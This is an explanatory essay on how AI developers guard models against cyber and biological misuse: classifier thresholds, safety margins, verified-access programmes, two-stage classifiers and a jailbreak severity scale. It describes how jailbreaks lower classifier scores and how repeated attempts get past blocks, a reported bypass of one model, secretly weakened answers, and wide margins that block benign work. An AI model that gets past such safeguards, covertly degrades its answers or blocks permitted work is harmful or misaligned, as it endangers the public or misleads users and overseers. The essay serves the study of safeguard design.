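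Approved organisations could avoid the cyber fallback by using Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable but launched without Fable's cyber safeguards. Opus 4.8 would answer a request that triggered the fallback on Fable, but Mythos would answer the same request itself. This lets Anthropic keep broad blocks on the public version while letting approved organisations use the model without them.

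### Weakening answers in secret

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard that Anthropic's announcement didn't mention. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the passage about it from the model's system card, where Anthropic describes its tests and safeguards. When a request concerned developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train one, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less effective without telling the user.

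Anthropic listed several ways to do this, including changing the prompt, altering the model's internal activity as it worked, and a small amount of extra training. It expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It said it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards.

Researchers objected within hours of the release. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic soon decided to make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said. Anthropic then sent flagged requests about frontier model development to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as it did with flagged requests about cybersecurity and biology.

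*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* offers a technical argument for secrecy as a possible reason for Anthropic's decision. An attacker who sees a block knows that the attempt has failed and can use this to improve the next one. A slightly worse answer is a much less useful signal. If this is right, a developer that makes a safeguard visible may have to block more neighbouring requests to get the same protection. Anthropic did warn that users might see more false positives after the change, but it attributed this to refining the classifiers to respond to new threats.

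The argument's strength depends on whether weakened answers would fool attackers. One reader of the essay replied that a well-resourced group would soon learn to recognise them. Another doubted this, because a group that had never seen the model's best work would have nothing to compare the answers with. The essay's author also asked why, if secrecy works so well, Anthropic hadn't used it against cyberattacks, where the danger seems greater.

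Secretly giving a weaker answer to a flagged request would be a bad idea because the flag may be wrong. Suppose a software maintainer asks for flaws in a file, and the system mistakes the maintainer for an intruder and returns only the trivial flaws. The maintainer may conclude that the code is safe and release it. A refusal would have been less harmful, because the maintainer would have known to look elsewhere.

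Secrecy also prevents users from reporting mistaken blocks, because they don't know the blocks happened. According to the essay, complaints about visible blocks have helped Anthropic make its classifiers more precise. One reader later got a visible fallback to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. The answer was good enough that the reader wouldn't have detected the switch without the notice.

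The safeguard could damage trust far beyond 0.03% of traffic, because anyone working near the boundary would have to wonder whether a poor answer was a mistake or deliberate. Safety researchers were among those affected, since much of their work resembles ordinary model development. The author's friends in the field couldn't tell whether their research would trigger the safeguard and were reluctant to use Fable at all.

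Making the safeguard visible didn't resolve every objection. Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast AI, complained to his followers that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while limiting what others could do with it. Goldman also quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, who objected to losing access and to the underhand way it happened. The reversal addressed the secrecy, but Anthropic still decides who can use its strongest model to build competing ones.

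### Action against accounts

A developer can also respond to a pattern of flagged requests by acting against the user. OpenAI describes several levels of action in its guidance for companies that build products on its models:

- OpenAI may delay an answer while it runs more checks. If the request passes, the user gets the answer a little late.
- If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning.
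- If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to GPT-5.

A company can attach a code to each request that identifies the individual user without revealing their name. OpenAI can then block one user without blocking the company's others. It currently applies these individual restrictions to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry.

When a request is flagged by mistake, the delay probably does the least harm, and the individual block is among the most harmful responses. OpenAI says it blocks a user only when it is highly confident of a violation, but it currently can't unblock a user's code. The company that built the product also has to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, or risk losing its own access.

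Acting only on repeated flags protects most people from random errors, but it protects specialists much less. Suppose a developer suspended anyone with three or more flags in 100 requests. If errors were independent, an ordinary user with a false positive rate of 0.1% would have about a 0.015% chance of suspension. At 5.7%, the rate Alfano and colleagues measured on benign security questions at their looser setting, the chance would be about 93%. A rule that counts flags therefore needs human review or some allowance for the user's profession.

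Anthropic also removes users who persistently try to get past its safeguards, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME (*New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring that all traffic on its Mythos-class models be stored for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It says the records will also help it find and reduce false positives. Business customers who had previously kept their data out of storage lose some privacy under this requirement.

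### Verified access

Checking users in advance can prevent some false positives. By May 2025, Anthropic let some users work without its classifiers after manually checking their organisations, their compliance with its policies and their information security. In April 2026, it began offering its first Mythos model to selected defenders through *Project Glasswing* (2026). The launch partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations got access.

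Anthropic initially favoured organisations whose security matters to very large numbers of people. For most partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Other organisations lobbied for access for two months, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and by early June Anthropic had expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments.

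Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms as of early December 2026:

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
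| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised testing of critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

Every level includes Mythos as well as recent Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic still prohibits activities such as extortion, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose. It also warns that its classifiers will sometimes block work that a user's level permits.

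The programme therefore opens up some benign work as well as the high-risk tier. Reverse engineering malware is benign under Fable's policy, but Anthropic lists malware analysis among the tasks that may require Defense Access. In such cases, verification compensates for a classifier that can't reliably recognise work the policy already allows.

Biology has a separate programme, so approval for penetration testing doesn't loosen the checks on virology. In August, Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants in a life sciences programme it was developing with the US government. The Life Sciences Verification Program now lets approved professionals use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards.

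OpenAI vets security researchers through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that members could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests. The model can analyse compiled software without the source code, a task that Fable 5.1 blocks for the general public. OpenAI also has a special access programme for beneficial life sciences work.

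Verification can greatly improve precision without changing the classifier. Suppose 1,000 professional testers and 10 intruders each ask Fable for an exploit, and Fable blocks every request. Only about 1% of the blocks stop an intruder. If 800 of the testers qualify for Mythos and take their requests there, Fable blocks 210 requests and nearly 5% of its blocks stop an intruder. But if one intruder also gets access, Mythos may answer a request that Fable would have blocked.

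Anthropic asks for a lot of evidence because of this risk. Applicants for Red Team Access must confirm that they use company-controlled devices, carry out background checks and restrict outgoing network connections. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two testers with professional certificates. It must also supply a recent contract, report or client reference. An approved firm then needs separate permission for each service it offers before it can work on clients' systems.

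These rules make sense as protection against impostors, but they favour established organisations. An independent tester with a signed contract can apply only for Defense Access, which doesn't cover penetration testing. The tester's work may be just as legitimate as a large firm's, and the client may be a small company that can't afford a large firm.

Anthropic may turn down some organisations for reasons unrelated to their competence. An October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* says that Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that somebody could force the applicant to hand over access. A defender in a country where that risk is high may therefore have to use weaker tools than an equally careful defender elsewhere. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

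In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton compares these checks to the rules that require banks to know their customers. The comparison helps explain why researchers can no longer do offensive security research from an anonymous account. But banks follow industry-wide laws, while Anthropic writes its own criteria and can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a policy violation. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days.

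Pogorelec reports that Claude Enterprise customers can also use Mythos 5.2 without being vetted for Anthropic's cyber programme. They do so through Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for flaws and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. The product limits the task instead of relying entirely on checks of the user, which suits a maintainer who wants to scan code but not a tester who needs to write an exploit.

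## How a threshold and its safety margin are set

Most users never go through a vetting programme, so what they can get from a model depends on the score at which its classifier starts to block. A developer can choose that score by comparing the harm done by letting a harmful request through with the harm done by blocking a legitimate one. Alternatively, it can decide what share of harmful requests the classifier must catch and accept the resulting false positives.

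### Comparing the costs of mistakes

Suppose a classifier estimates that a request has a probability *p* of being harmful. Answering it is a mistake with probability *p*, and this mistake, a false negative, costs C_FN. Blocking it is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, and this false positive costs C_FP. Blocking has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*) × C_FP is less than *p* × C_FN, so the developer should block when

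*p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing a harmful request is as bad as blocking a benign one, the system should block any request that is more likely harmful than not. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false block, the threshold falls to 1 in 10,001, or about 0.01%. About 9,999 in 10,000 requests that only just reach this threshold are benign. Requests with higher scores are more often harmful, but harmful requests are so rare that most blocked requests will still come from innocent people. This follows from treating a miss as so much worse than a false block, and doesn't mean the classifier is faulty.

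In *Don't Walk the Line*, Ball and Haupt (2025) also count the benefit *u* that the user gets from an answer. They assign a penalty of 1 to an unsafe answer and λ to a wrongly blocked one. In their model, blocking is better when *p* is at least (*u* + λ) ÷ (1 + λ), which is the rule above when *u* is zero. A more useful answer raises the threshold because the developer gives up more by blocking it.

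The rule applies to the additional requests that a lower threshold would block, and an average over all blocked requests can hide how many of those are false blocks. Suppose a miss is as bad as 10,000 false blocks, 10 requests in a million are harmful, and the rest resemble benign security questions. The lower of the two thresholds that Alfano and colleagues tested would produce an average of about 7,200 false blocks for each harmful request caught, which is within that limit. But the higher threshold would already catch most of those harmful requests, and moving to the lower one would add about 33,000 false blocks for each extra catch, so the developer should keep the higher threshold.

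### Requiring a certain recall

A developer that doesn't want to quantify the harm of a miss can decide what recall it needs and then choose the highest threshold that achieves it. This gives the classifier's lowest possible false positive rate at that recall.

In a simple example, the raw scores (not probabilities) of benign requests form a bell curve centred on 0 and those of harmful requests form another centred on 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so every threshold lets some harmful requests through and blocks some benign ones. A better classifier would move the curves further apart, for example by centring the harmful scores on 4.

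| Centre of harmful scores | Threshold | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 84% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 1 | 98% | 16% |
| 4 | 2 | 98% | 2.3% |

If the developer requires 98% recall, the first classifier has to block 16% of benign requests and the better one only 2.3%. Each further gain in recall also adds more blocked benign requests than the last. To reach 99.9%, the first classifier would need a threshold just below 0, which would block more than half of benign requests.

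Some developers instead fix the false positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues used both approaches in a system with two classifiers in sequence. They set the first classifier to flag the vast majority of attacks by the company's own testers, and the second to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations when used alone.

Google DeepMind chose a threshold by combining the two error rates into a single number. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers gave a weight of 50 to the false positive rate on ordinary requests and a weight of 5 to the share of attacks missed. These weights apply to rates, and ordinary requests vastly outnumber attacks, so a false block does not count ten times as much as a missed attack. If 10 requests in a million are attacks, one percentage point of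 false positives is about 10,000 false blocks per million requests, while one percentage point of misses is a tenth of an attack. One missed attack then counts as much as 10,000 false blocks. If one request in a thousand is an attack, a missed attack counts as much as only 100 false blocks.

Kramár and colleagues considered occasional false positives on "hard negatives" acceptable and gave them a weight of only 2 in the final test score. Hard negatives are harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as one asking how attackers carried out the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. The probe the researchers selected flagged 6.7% of short hard negatives and 0.7% of ordinary coding requests.

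### Pricing a catastrophe

The expected-cost rule needs a value for C_FN, but nobody knows how much harm results, on average, from answering a request that might contribute to a biological attack. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that they don't know how bad the two mistakes are relative to each other, and they treat them as equally bad in their experiments.

This is a serious objection because the result is sensitive to the price. With the first pair of bell curves and 10 harmful requests in a million, the expected-cost rule gives these thresholds:

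| Cost of a miss, in false blocks | Threshold | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.03 | 49% | 0.12% |
| 10,000 | 2.27 | 77% | 1.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.50 | 93% | 6.7% |

Experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100 about how much harm a missed request causes. In this example, that disagreement would change the false positive rate by a factor of more than 50.

A developer that requires a fixed recall doesn't have to say how much worse a miss is than a false block, but its choice still implies a ratio. Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 would block about 136,000 more benign requests and stop 1.4 more harmful ones per million requests. A developer that does this is acting as if a miss were at least 100,000 times as bad as a false block. It may have another reason for choosing 98% recall, such as a promise to a regulator. Without one, it can't justify choosing 98% over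 99.9% unless it weighs the harm of misses against the harm of false blocks.

Treating a catastrophe as infinitely bad doesn't help set a threshold. The rule would then block every request with any chance of contributing to a catastrophe, and the developer couldn't justify releasing the model.

C_FN is the harm from an average miss, and most misses don't lead to a catastrophe. The user may lack the skill to act on the answer, or may have been able to find it elsewhere. If one miss in a million led to a disaster as bad as 10 billion false blocks, the average miss would be as bad as 10,000 false blocks. Experts can debate the probability and size of the disaster separately, though they will be very unsure of both.

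A precautionary approach favours a lower threshold when the evidence is poor. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI recognises this principle for risks that scientists can't yet assess fully, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. But precaution doesn't determine how much lower the threshold should be.

### Whether the scores are reliable

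The expected-cost rule also assumes that the scores are calibrated, so that 20% of the requests with a score of 0.2 really are harmful. Developers usually check this on test sets that contain far more harmful requests than real traffic does. Suppose half the requests in the test set are harmful, compared with 10 in a million in real use. At any given score, the odds of harm are then about 100,000 times lower in real use. A score of 0.91 means odds of 10 to 1 in the test set but about 1 to 10,000 in real traffic. The rule would therefore set the threshold at about 0.91 if a miss were 10,000 times as bad as a false block, which is very cautious even though 0.91 looks lenient.

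Even a well-designed method may base its threshold on little data. *RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks a model's first response against a score for the request. If the model answered a request that scores above a refusal threshold, the system replaces the answer with a refusal. If the model refused a request that scores below a second, lower threshold, the system asks it to try again. Otherwise, the system leaves the response unchanged.

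Chang and colleagues set a separate refusal threshold for each of three small open models, so that no more than 5% of benign requests should exceed it. They had only 75 benign requests to set each threshold with, so its position depended on about three of them. The method guarantees the 5% limit only for new requests that resemble those 75. On other test sets, the probe that supplies most of the scores gave 7% to 10% of benign requests a score of at least 0.70, and all three thresholds were 0.70 or lower. Setting a 0.1% limit in the same way would take at least 999 benign requests.

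They also tried refusal thresholds from 0.70 to 0.95 to see how the errors changed. The table compares the errors at 0.70 and 0.95, using harmful requests from the Do-Not-Answer test set and benign ones from XSTest.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, at 0.70 and at 0.95 | Benign requests refused, at 0.70 and at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 83% → 73% | 15% → 14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 93% → 76% | 14% → 11% |
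| Qwen3-4B | 93% → 81% | 15% → 13% |

Raising the threshold lowered recall by 10 to 17 percentage points and let through only one to three more benign requests out of 100. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, recall fell by no more than 6 points.

One reason for the small benefit is that many of the refusals came from the models themselves. On a harder set of benign requests, Qwen3-4B refused 55% without RISA. Raising the refusal threshold stops the system from adding refusals, but it can't remove those the model makes on its own. A developer that gets complaints about over-refusal therefore needs to find out whether the model or the added system is responsible before changing a threshold.

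Both rules assume that the test set resembles what users will send, and a threshold can fail badly when it doesn't. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested an existing method that uses a fixed threshold to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. On a Llama model, the method classified many ordinary mathematics problems as harmful.

Kramár and colleagues found larger failures when they moved from short prompts to very long ones. They made the long prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens, by adding whole code repositories to a request. One probe flagged 1.1% of short benign prompts but 82% of long ones. Another missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks inside long prompts. Each probe used the same threshold for short and long prompts.

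The probes failed in opposite ways because they combined their scores differently. The first used the highest scores anywhere in the prompt, and a longer prompt was more likely to contain a misleadingly high one. The second used a weighted average, in which hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens could outweigh a short attack. Kramár and colleagues got better results by averaging scores over windows of ten tokens and using the highest average. That probe flagged 1.2% of long benign prompts and missed 3.0% of long attacks. Training a probe on long prompts also worked but was 22 times as expensive.

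### What the safety margin is

Anthropic uses "safety margin" for requests that it deliberately blocks even though they are probably benign. If scores are calibrated, the margin can be defined exactly as every request whose probability of being one the policy is meant to block is at least the threshold but below 50%. A threshold of 0.01% therefore gives a margin from 0.01% to 50%, while a threshold of 50% leaves no margin.

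Anthropic illustrates the idea with a line of requests that runs from benign through ambiguous to harmful. Its classifiers are supposed to block the ambiguous and harmful ones, and the margin extends the block to some of the benign ones, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic describes the margin for Fable 5 as much larger than in any earlier launch, but doesn't give its size. The share of benign requests inside the margin would be the most informative measure, since a wide range of scores may contain very few benign requests. In the bell-curve example, lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 blocks an additional 13.6% of all benign requests.

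A few of the requests inside the margin are harmful, which is why the margin exists. The rest are false positives. Some benign requests outside the margin are also false positives, because they look suspicious enough to score above one half. Removing the margin would not help the people who send those requests.

In June 2026, Anthropic described benign requests blocked by the margin as false positives, but its September system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. That definition excludes requests that the margin blocks on purpose, so a developer could widen its margin, block more benign requests and still report fewer false positives. Developers can avoid this problem by counting every blocked request that the policy allows, whether or not the block was deliberate.

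The margin is also different from a tier, though people can confuse the two. A request's tier depends on what the user asks for, not on its score. A request to scan a public server is low-risk dual use however the user words it, but one wording may score inside the margin and another below it. If Anthropic raised the threshold, fewer scanning requests would fall inside the margin, but all of them would still be low-risk dual use.

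In machine-learning theory, a margin is the distance between a classifier's boundary and the examples nearest to it. A wide margin benefits everyone because the classifier separates the two groups cleanly. Widening a safety margin, by contrast, blocks more benign requests without improving the classifier.

In the EU's code, a "safety margin" applies to a whole model. It is room for error in the decision about whether to release the model, and doesn't determine which requests the model will answer. Under the code, which is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, developers of the most advanced models must decide before release whether each large-scale risk is acceptable, by comparing it with risk tiers based on what the model can do. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers must define these tiers in advance, so they can't adjust their tolerance just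 before a release. According to Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, the margin allows for gaps in the model's tests and for the chance that someone will get past its safeguards.

Anthropic also uses "tier" for capability levels in its compliance framework. A Tier 1 model can give meaningful technical help with known kinds of cyberattack, and a Tier 2 model can carry out whole operations by itself and develop new methods. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but found it was getting closer to Tier 2. It cited the model's increased cyber capabilities as the reason for a wider safety margin on Fable 5.1. A model's progress towards a dangerous capability level can therefore lead its developer to block more requests, even though the two kinds of margin measure different things.

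### Three changes that look alike

A developer can reduce the number of blocks by redrawing the policy line, raising the threshold or training a better classifier. In each case, users see previously blocked requests go through, but the effects on safety differ.

Suppose a system correctly blocks all 1,000 requests it receives each day to find flaws in source code, and the developer then decides to allow such requests. Until the developer retrains the classifier, these blocks count as false positives, but recall measured against the new policy may not fall. Error rates can't show whether the change was wise, because they only measure how well the classifier follows the policy.

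The bell curves show how hard it is to tell the other two changes apart. With the first classifier, a threshold of 1 blocks 16% of benign requests. Raising the threshold to 2 reduces this to 2.3%, with or without a switch to the better classifier. Innocent users would notice no difference, but recall falls to 84% without the switch and stays at 98% with it.

A developer can also use a better classifier to catch more harmful requests instead of blocking fewer benign ones. With a threshold of 1, it catches 99.9% of harmful requests but still blocks 16% of benign ones, so users might reasonably conclude that nothing had improved.

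To separate these changes, a developer has to run the old and new systems on the same requests, labeled under the same policy. If recall stays the same and false positives fall, the classifier has become better at telling the two groups apart. If both fall, the developer may simply have raised the threshold.

Anthropic reported changes of all three kinds for Fable 5.1. It allowed searches for flaws in source code, chose a wider safety margin, and updated the safeguards so that they produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch. It didn't say whether the margin is wider than Fable 5's or only wider than that of Opus 5, which has looser safeguards.

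Anthropic's tests support part of this account. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less coding work than Fable 5 in real traffic that a language model had graded as purely defensive. Fable 5.1's classifiers also reached the maximum score on a separate test of harmful requests. That result is reassuring about ordinary harmful requests, but a maximum score can't show how much room for error is left.

### Two classifiers in sequence

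Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards have the same two-stage design that Anthropic tried on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe that takes little compute checks all traffic and sends anything that looks related to cybersecurity to a stronger classifier. The system then uses both results to decide whether to block.

If the second stage checks only what the first one flags, it can't catch a harmful request that the first one missed. The first stage's threshold therefore has to be low, which is acceptable because users don't notice a false alarm at that stage.

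How well the two stages work together depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose the system blocks a request only when both stages flag it, and each stage misses 5% of harmful requests. The first stage flags 5% of benign requests, and the second would flag 1% if it saw them all.

| How the stages' mistakes overlap | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 90% | 0.05% |
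| As much overlap as possible | 95% | 1% |

Shared misses do no extra harm here, because a miss by either stage is enough to let a request through. Shared false alarms are much worse, because the second stage then fails to clear innocent people whom the first stage flagged. In a system where either stage can block by itself, shared misses are the main danger.

For exchanges that the probe flagged, Cunningham and colleagues combined the scores from both stages, weighting the probe at 55% and the larger classifier at 45%, rather than simply requiring both to agree. A very high score from one could therefore make up for a lower score from the other. By itself, the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the other classifiers did, which is a good reason not to let it block requests alone.

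They compared four designs for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

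In the third design, the small classifier ran on all traffic and the larger one on about 10%. The small classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger one for the same traffic, so together they used about 43% as much as running the larger one on everything. The final design, in the last row, used about 5.5% as much, because the probe uses almost no compute and sent 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. That is roughly an eightfold saving over the third design. The second and third designs refused slightly less traffic than the final one, so the main benefits of the last step were lower compute and, in Anthropic's tests, better protection against attackers.

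Anthropic's first version of these classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 conversations, or 19 of them, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the new system's added computation at about 1% and its refusals at 0.05%, which it describes as an 87% drop in refusals.

The drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% is probably smaller than it looks, because the first figure is a share of conversations and the second is a share of individual queries, and a conversation can contain many queries. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their comparison, it refused 0.073% of real traffic. The new system refused about a third less than that. The reduction in computation is much more convincing. But these figures come from classifiers for a narrow subject, with thresholds chosen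 to keep refusals rare, so they can't be used to estimate how often Fable 5 blocked people.

Google DeepMind's version has two thresholds for the probe. The system allows requests that score below the lower one, blocks those that score above the upper one, and sends anything in between to a language model. Unlike Anthropic's design, it can block a request on the probe's score alone. Running the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as running the language model. Kramár and colleagues got a lower error rate by sending 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash than by using either the probe or Gemini alone, though the uncertainty was large. Sending more requests to Gemini eventually made the results worse. Their findings have informed the probes that Google now uses on Gemini.

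### Keeping answers away from the threshold

All these methods are meant to sort the model's answers better without changing the answers themselves. Ball and Haupt instead trained the model to avoid answers that are hard for a classifier to judge, a method they call boundary guidance.

This could help because, in their cost model, answers near the threshold have the worst expected result if all answers are equally useful. Below the threshold, showing an answer becomes riskier as its probability of harm rises. Above it, the system blocks the answer, and the block is most likely to be a mistake just above the line. Developers often train models only to lower the classifier's estimate of harm, which can leave many answers just below the line.

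During training, the model earned a reward for usefulness, *u*, adjusted by the classifier's probability of harm, *p*:

- If *p* was below 0.5, the reward was *u* − *p*.
- If *p* was 0.5 or more, the reward was *u* + *p*.

The second line looks strange because it gives a higher reward to an answer that is more clearly harmful. Ball and Haupt reason that the filter will reliably block such an answer, so it does no damage. But their cost model doesn't fully support the formula. The formula gives a flagrantly harmful answer a higher reward than a perfectly safe one of equal usefulness, while under the cost model, the harmful answer is never better when both mistakes are equally bad.

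The models still became safer in practice. Ball and Haupt trained four small open models on 7,880 prompts, including jailbreaks, harmful questions and ordinary requests, and used GPT-4.1 to grade the results. The average harmfulness score fell for all four, for example from 0.19 to 0.04 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Helpfulness rose slightly for three of them and fell by 0.05 points for the largest, a drop that could easily be chance.

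The usefulness reward mattered most for the smallest model. When Ball and Haupt trained it on the classifier's score alone, it learned to refuse almost everything, and its helpfulness score fell from 2.13 to 1.40. The three larger models did about as well without the usefulness reward.

Boundary guidance could help with dual-use requests if it leads a model to give clearly safe general advice instead of borderline detail. But Ball and Haupt put the boundary at 0.5, which leaves no safety margin. A developer with a much lower threshold would have to lower the reward's boundary to match, or the model might learn to give answers that score 0.2 and get blocked. Training against a classifier also risks teaching the model to write harmful answers that the classifier scores as safe.

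## Whether a wider margin makes misuse harder

Besides catching harmful requests that happen to look innocent, the safety margin should make jailbreaks less useful, according to Anthropic. The argument has four steps:

1. Requests run in order from harmless to very dangerous, and the classifier's scores roughly follow that order.
2. Most jailbreaks get a request only a little way past the point where the classifier starts to block.
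3. If that point lies well among the harmless requests, most jailbreaks unlock only answers that would probably have done no harm.
4. This protection is worth more than the answers that innocent users lose.

Suppose an intruder finds a wording that gets one normally blocked request past Fable's classifier. If Fable blocks only clearly dangerous work, that request is dangerous, and the intruder may get an exploit. If Fable also blocks many routine searches for flaws, the request may be one of those, and the intruder would then get only what a free scanner would have provided.

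### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into three kinds by what they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request inside the safety margin, or sometimes to an ambiguous one. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and Anthropic usually rates it as low to moderate in severity because the attacker can't do much else with it. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to jailbreaks, and expects many minor ones and some narrow harmful ones. At the end of June 2026, it knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 and considered all the jailbreaks reported by then to be minor.

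Others described the same events differently. An AI hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after the launch, but Anthropic said it wasn't a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the bypass Amazon researchers found in June apparently gave them information useful for cyberattacks. Both descriptions of the Amazon bypass could be true, since information can be useful to an attacker and also available from a dozen other models. Whether a jailbreak counts as minor depends on which of those facts matters more.

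The share of jailbreaks that are minor is also poor evidence that the margin works. Suppose attackers know 10 jailbreaks that get seriously harmful answers from a model with no margin. The developer adds a wide margin, and testers find 90 jailbreaks that get answers from inside it. Now 90% of known jailbreaks are minor, but the original 10 may still work. To support the argument, a developer needs evidence that harmful jailbreaks have become rarer or harder to find.

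### Grading a jailbreak

In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, which it had worked on with its Project Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, which is critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on scores on four axes:

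| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little work turns it into an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
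| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns skill in cybersecurity, and ease of weaponisation skill in using language models. A jailbreak can therefore be very hard to operate but still valuable to an expert hacker. If it produces many answers and only an expert could tell which work, its capability gain is lower, because the attacker still needs that expertise.

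A score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment at CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which Anthropic may raise but can't lower. It might raise the level if the jailbreak reveals a critical unknown flaw in widely used software, if nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, or if combining it with other jailbreaks makes it more dangerous. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A demonstration of SQL injection, a common way to attack databases, is CJS-0 if it comes from ordinary tutorials.

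Capability gain depends on the date of the assessment. In the Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that gets a model to find the flaw today scores CJS-0, although the same output would have scored higher in December 2021. An unfixed jailbreak can therefore become less severe as other tools improve, or more severe if, for example, it still works on the developer's next, more capable model.

Under these rules, many minor jailbreaks are CJS-0 almost by definition. Anthropic's low-risk tier, which overlaps considerably with the margin, includes finding flaws that other tools can already find, so a jailbreak that unlocks only those searches gives the attacker nothing new. The most important judgement in the procedure is therefore whether other tools can find the same flaws. The floor rule stops a developer from lowering the level after adding up the scores, but not from giving a low score for capability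 gain.

Discoverability has a different weakness because its score reflects what defenders know about who has a technique. A technique that a trusted researcher found and kept secret scores zero, even though a hostile group may also have found it and kept it secret.

### Which jailbreaks a margin stops

The bell curves used earlier to explain thresholds can also show how a margin affects an attacker. Scores for benign requests are centred on 0, and scores for harmful ones on 3. Suppose a jailbreak lowers a harmful request's score by a fixed amount without making the request less harmful.

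| Jailbreak lowers the score by | Recall at a threshold of 2 | Recall at a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no jailbreak) | 84% | 98% |
| 1 | 50% | 84% |
| 2 | 16% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 2% |

Lowering the threshold by 1 exactly cancels a jailbreak that lowers scores by 1. The wider margin adds about 14 percentage points of recall when there is no jailbreak, 34 points against the two weaker jailbreaks and 2 points against the strongest. It also blocks another 13.6% of benign requests in every row. A margin therefore helps most against jailbreaks of moderate strength, and the argument for it depends on strong ones being rare.

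Attackers can also try more than once. If attempts were independent, an attacker without a jailbreak would need about 6 tries on average to get a harmful request past the higher threshold and about 44 to get past the lower one. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from each block. But 43 blocked requests are easy to notice, so the developer may be able to close the account before the attacker succeeds.

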